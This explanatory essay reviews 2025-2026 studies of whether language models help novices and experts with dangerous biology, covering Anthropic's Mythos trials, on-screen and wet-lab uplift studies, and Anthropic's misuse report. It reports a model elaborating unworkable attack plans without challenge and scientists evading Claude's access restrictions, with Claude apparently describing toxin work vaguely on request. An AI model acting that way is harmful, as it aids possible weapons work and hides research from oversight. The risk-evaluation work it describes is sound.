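In April 2026 Anthropic reported two further trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. By then it was applying safeguards against the novice threat and was studying a harder question, whether a model could help attackers such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts create new weapons far more destructive than known ones. In one trial, ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model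 and likely to succeed, and thought the results similar to those for earlier models. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. The trial found flaws in the plans, but Anthropic described no control group, so the results don't show how much the model improved them.

The other trial had a control group. Biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published procedure, and graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and Anthropic reported that they did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model was probably not less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four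 days to complete its 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three, and with about ten people in each group, a difference of one failure may be mostly chance.

Anthropic's later assessments drew similar complaints about small numbers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that this judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. The reviewers recommended giving independent assessors the unpublished data and letting them publish their conclusions.

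## Biology tasks on screen, in the laboratory and in real use

The planning trials all ended with a document, and, as Ho and Berg objected, a written test does not measure physical skill. The results can therefore overstate or understate what someone could do in a laboratory. A novice may copy out a sound protocol and then ruin the first experiment. A plan with a serious mistake may still succeed if its author notices the failure and works out why.

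Evidence published in 2026 shows somewhat more directly what people can do. It comes from novices answering hard biology questions, novices working in a laboratory, and records of what scientists asked Claude to help with.

### Answering questions on a screen

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models, worked with SecureBio on the on-screen study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming exercises. In one condition participants could use several leading models from 2025, and in the other they had only the internet. The time limit was an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

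Novices with LLMs answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without them, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), slightly overstates this change because it is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. The effect is large, much larger than any in the RAND or OpenAI planning trials. Novices with LLMs still got most questions wrong, partly because many answers counted as correct only if the participant had picked every true statement in a list.

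Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. But the experts could not use LLMs and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The result is notable, but it does not show that novices with LLMs have a specialist's ability.

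There were also few novices. Ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but ten people can't represent untrained users in general.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using LLMs scored 25.3%. Uplift on such tests could therefore grow without any improvement in the models, if people learned to use them better or trust them more. The gap also suggests a limit to what the tests measure, since someone can score well by giving a model the question and copying its answer, but can't do laboratory work that way.

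The longest task, a virology design problem in several stages, most resembled a real project, and it was the only set on which LLMs gave no advantage. Participants with LLMs scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. All participants had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues thought this meant they only had to read the literature, not search it. If they are right, much of the gain on other tasks came from finding and combining public information, which is roughly what OpenAI had claimed for GPT-4. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is only weak evidence.

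On safeguards, they reported that 89.6% of participants with LLMs had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. That figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, and some participants may have met a refusal without mentioning it.

LLMs also made people more confident, with some justification. When they said they were completely certain, participants with LLMs averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for participants without them. A confident mistake may waste a week of work in a laboratory, rather than just losing one mark on a test.

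### Eight weeks at the bench

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

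The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were harmless, but the three core ones modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used an LLM.

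| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

LLMs made no detectable difference to the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. They may well have helped with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), which the group with LLMs also finished about six days sooner. But the P-values for cell culture come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would roughly double them and put even the regular attenders' result right at the usual threshold of 0.05. Cell culture was also only one of several tasks tested.

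Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. Active Site had planned for completion rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12% in a survey. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. The trial does rule out their prediction that about a quarter of LLM users would complete the sequence.

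Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate handicap to a substantial benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. Pooling also uses results from each task to estimate the effect on the others, so the good result in cell culture raises the estimate for tasks that hardly anyone completed. This is reasonable if LLMs help about equally with all the tasks, but the reanalysis described below gives some reason to doubt that they do.

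The LLMs look slightly more helpful when judged by progress through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent. Still, they suggest that LLMs helped people get started and get further, even if they didn't help them finish within eight weeks. Someone with more time might use that head start to finish.

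Completing the tasks also required much less than making a virus unaided. The researchers supplied the laboratory, left out the work of obtaining materials and simplified some of the procedures. However, the participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions. The completion rates are useful for comparing the two groups, but not for estimating how many novices could make a weapon.

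Uplift in a trial also does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would accompany a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasters had been too optimistic about the trial's participants, but their judgement does attempt to relate uplift to risk, which the GPT-4 system card did not.

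### Wrong advice or missing skill

One explanation for the null result is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily supply. Their opinions fit this explanation quite well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, LLM users came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

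Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went through transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the LLM group, concentrating on a task that required assembling pieces of DNA. It was the only one of the five tasks in which the LLM group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Before doing any manual work, participants had to choose suitable pieces and a suitable method. This problem can be solved entirely on a computer, but the models often got it wrong.

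The original analysis had missed how often this happened. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) eventually succeeded, which suggested that most people had failed at the manual stage. But many had requested both right and wrong materials. Their notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

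Much of the failure on this task came before anyone needed manual skill, so the trial is weaker evidence for a tacit-knowledge barrier than it first seemed. But the 41% doesn't measure uplift, because all of these people had LLMs and the figure includes no comparison group. It also doesn't predict what better advice would achieve. Applied to all 60 people who requested materials, it would imply about 25 successes instead of 12, but those who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't, and some of the others would have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and say only that the success rate at the manual stage "could be as high as" 41%.

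They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions much better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if someone repeats the trial. In early November 2026, they still described laboratory studies with more advanced models as future work, and no such trial appears to have been published since. The best controlled evidence about novices in a laboratory therefore concerns models more than a year old.

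Tests of the newest models have mostly been done on screen. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A laboratory's decision isn't necessarily the best one available, so 41% may slightly understate the agents' ability, but choosing the next experiment is a large part of what experienced scientists can do and novices can't.

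OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Its premise is that charts and images from published papers are tidier than the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, provides some evidence of the same gap among professionals. It found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

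### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

Scientists at SecureBio think people rely on this barrier too much. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which a great many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and thousands of students, some of them still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

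The opposing view is that written or spoken advice can't replace practice and mentoring, and that laboratory work goes wrong in ways beginners don't recognise. Hong and colleagues give this some support, suggesting, for example, that judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. They also note that, because novices are worse at spotting bad answers, a model's scores on expert-written questions may be a poor measure of how useful it is to a beginner.

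Active Site's data fit parts of both arguments. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it alone within eight weeks, which favours Jia and colleagues. The very low completion rate for the full sequence favours their opponents, but less strongly after the reanalysis, because choosing the wrong materials is mostly a failure of explicit knowledge. The degree figures are weaker evidence than the cell-culture result because students normally have teachers and a lone attacker may not.

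The dispute depends on whether a dangerous project needs only the basic skills, and public trials with harmless tasks can't settle that. If novices can learn those skills from videos, the danger is greater than many people assume, but LLMs are responsible for less of it. LLMs would add most to the danger where a project needs knowledge that is hard to find but that a model can put into words, such as which materials to choose or why an experiment failed. The 2025 models were unreliable at that kind of choice.

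### What scientists asked Claude to do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people pursuing their own aims, unlike trial participants, who do what researchers ask. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases in which working scientists got around restrictions on where people may use Claude.

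Two cases involved research on changing viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. In the first, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application connected to a military research institute, though Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents. In the second, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker Claude models over several weeks about study design and data analysis. A third scientist used a newer model to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The remaining two used Claude in computational work on toxins and presented that work as largely medical. One asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

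Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself because they are current public health threats. He added that armed forces also fund research to protect their own troops. Koblentz said secrecy can indicate a weapons programme. Evading Anthropic's restrictions could be a sign of such secrecy, or of scientists wanting the best available tools. He would need to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and the country's other activities to tell the difference. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also stresses that intent is hard to determine when sophisticated users can hide their motives.

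Even if the intent were clear, the cases would show attempted use, not uplift. Nobody knows how far these scientists would have got using colleagues, a search engine or another company's model. Anthropic judged that Claude had provided "primarily clerical" help in the second case, and in the third the model must have saved a lot of writing time. But a quicker grant application is several steps from a completed experiment, and further still from a weapon. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude.

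Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists. The report is still valuable evidence that trained researchers want these models enough to evade controls, which no trial could have shown.

These scientists are also quite unlike the people in the trials. They have training, colleagues and institutional support, and some have access to specialised laboratories and dangerous samples. The obstacles that stopped most of Active Site's participants would hardly slow them down. A model may save them only a little time, but a small improvement to a capable research programme could matter more than a large one to a novice who still fails. The toxin research went largely unblocked partly because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

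Laboratory studies have therefore done far more to test the GPT-4 card's claim that untrained people stand to benefit most than to test whether experts do. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), called for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin immediately. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which the leading companies released several new models. A trial with experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and dual-use work needs closer supervision.
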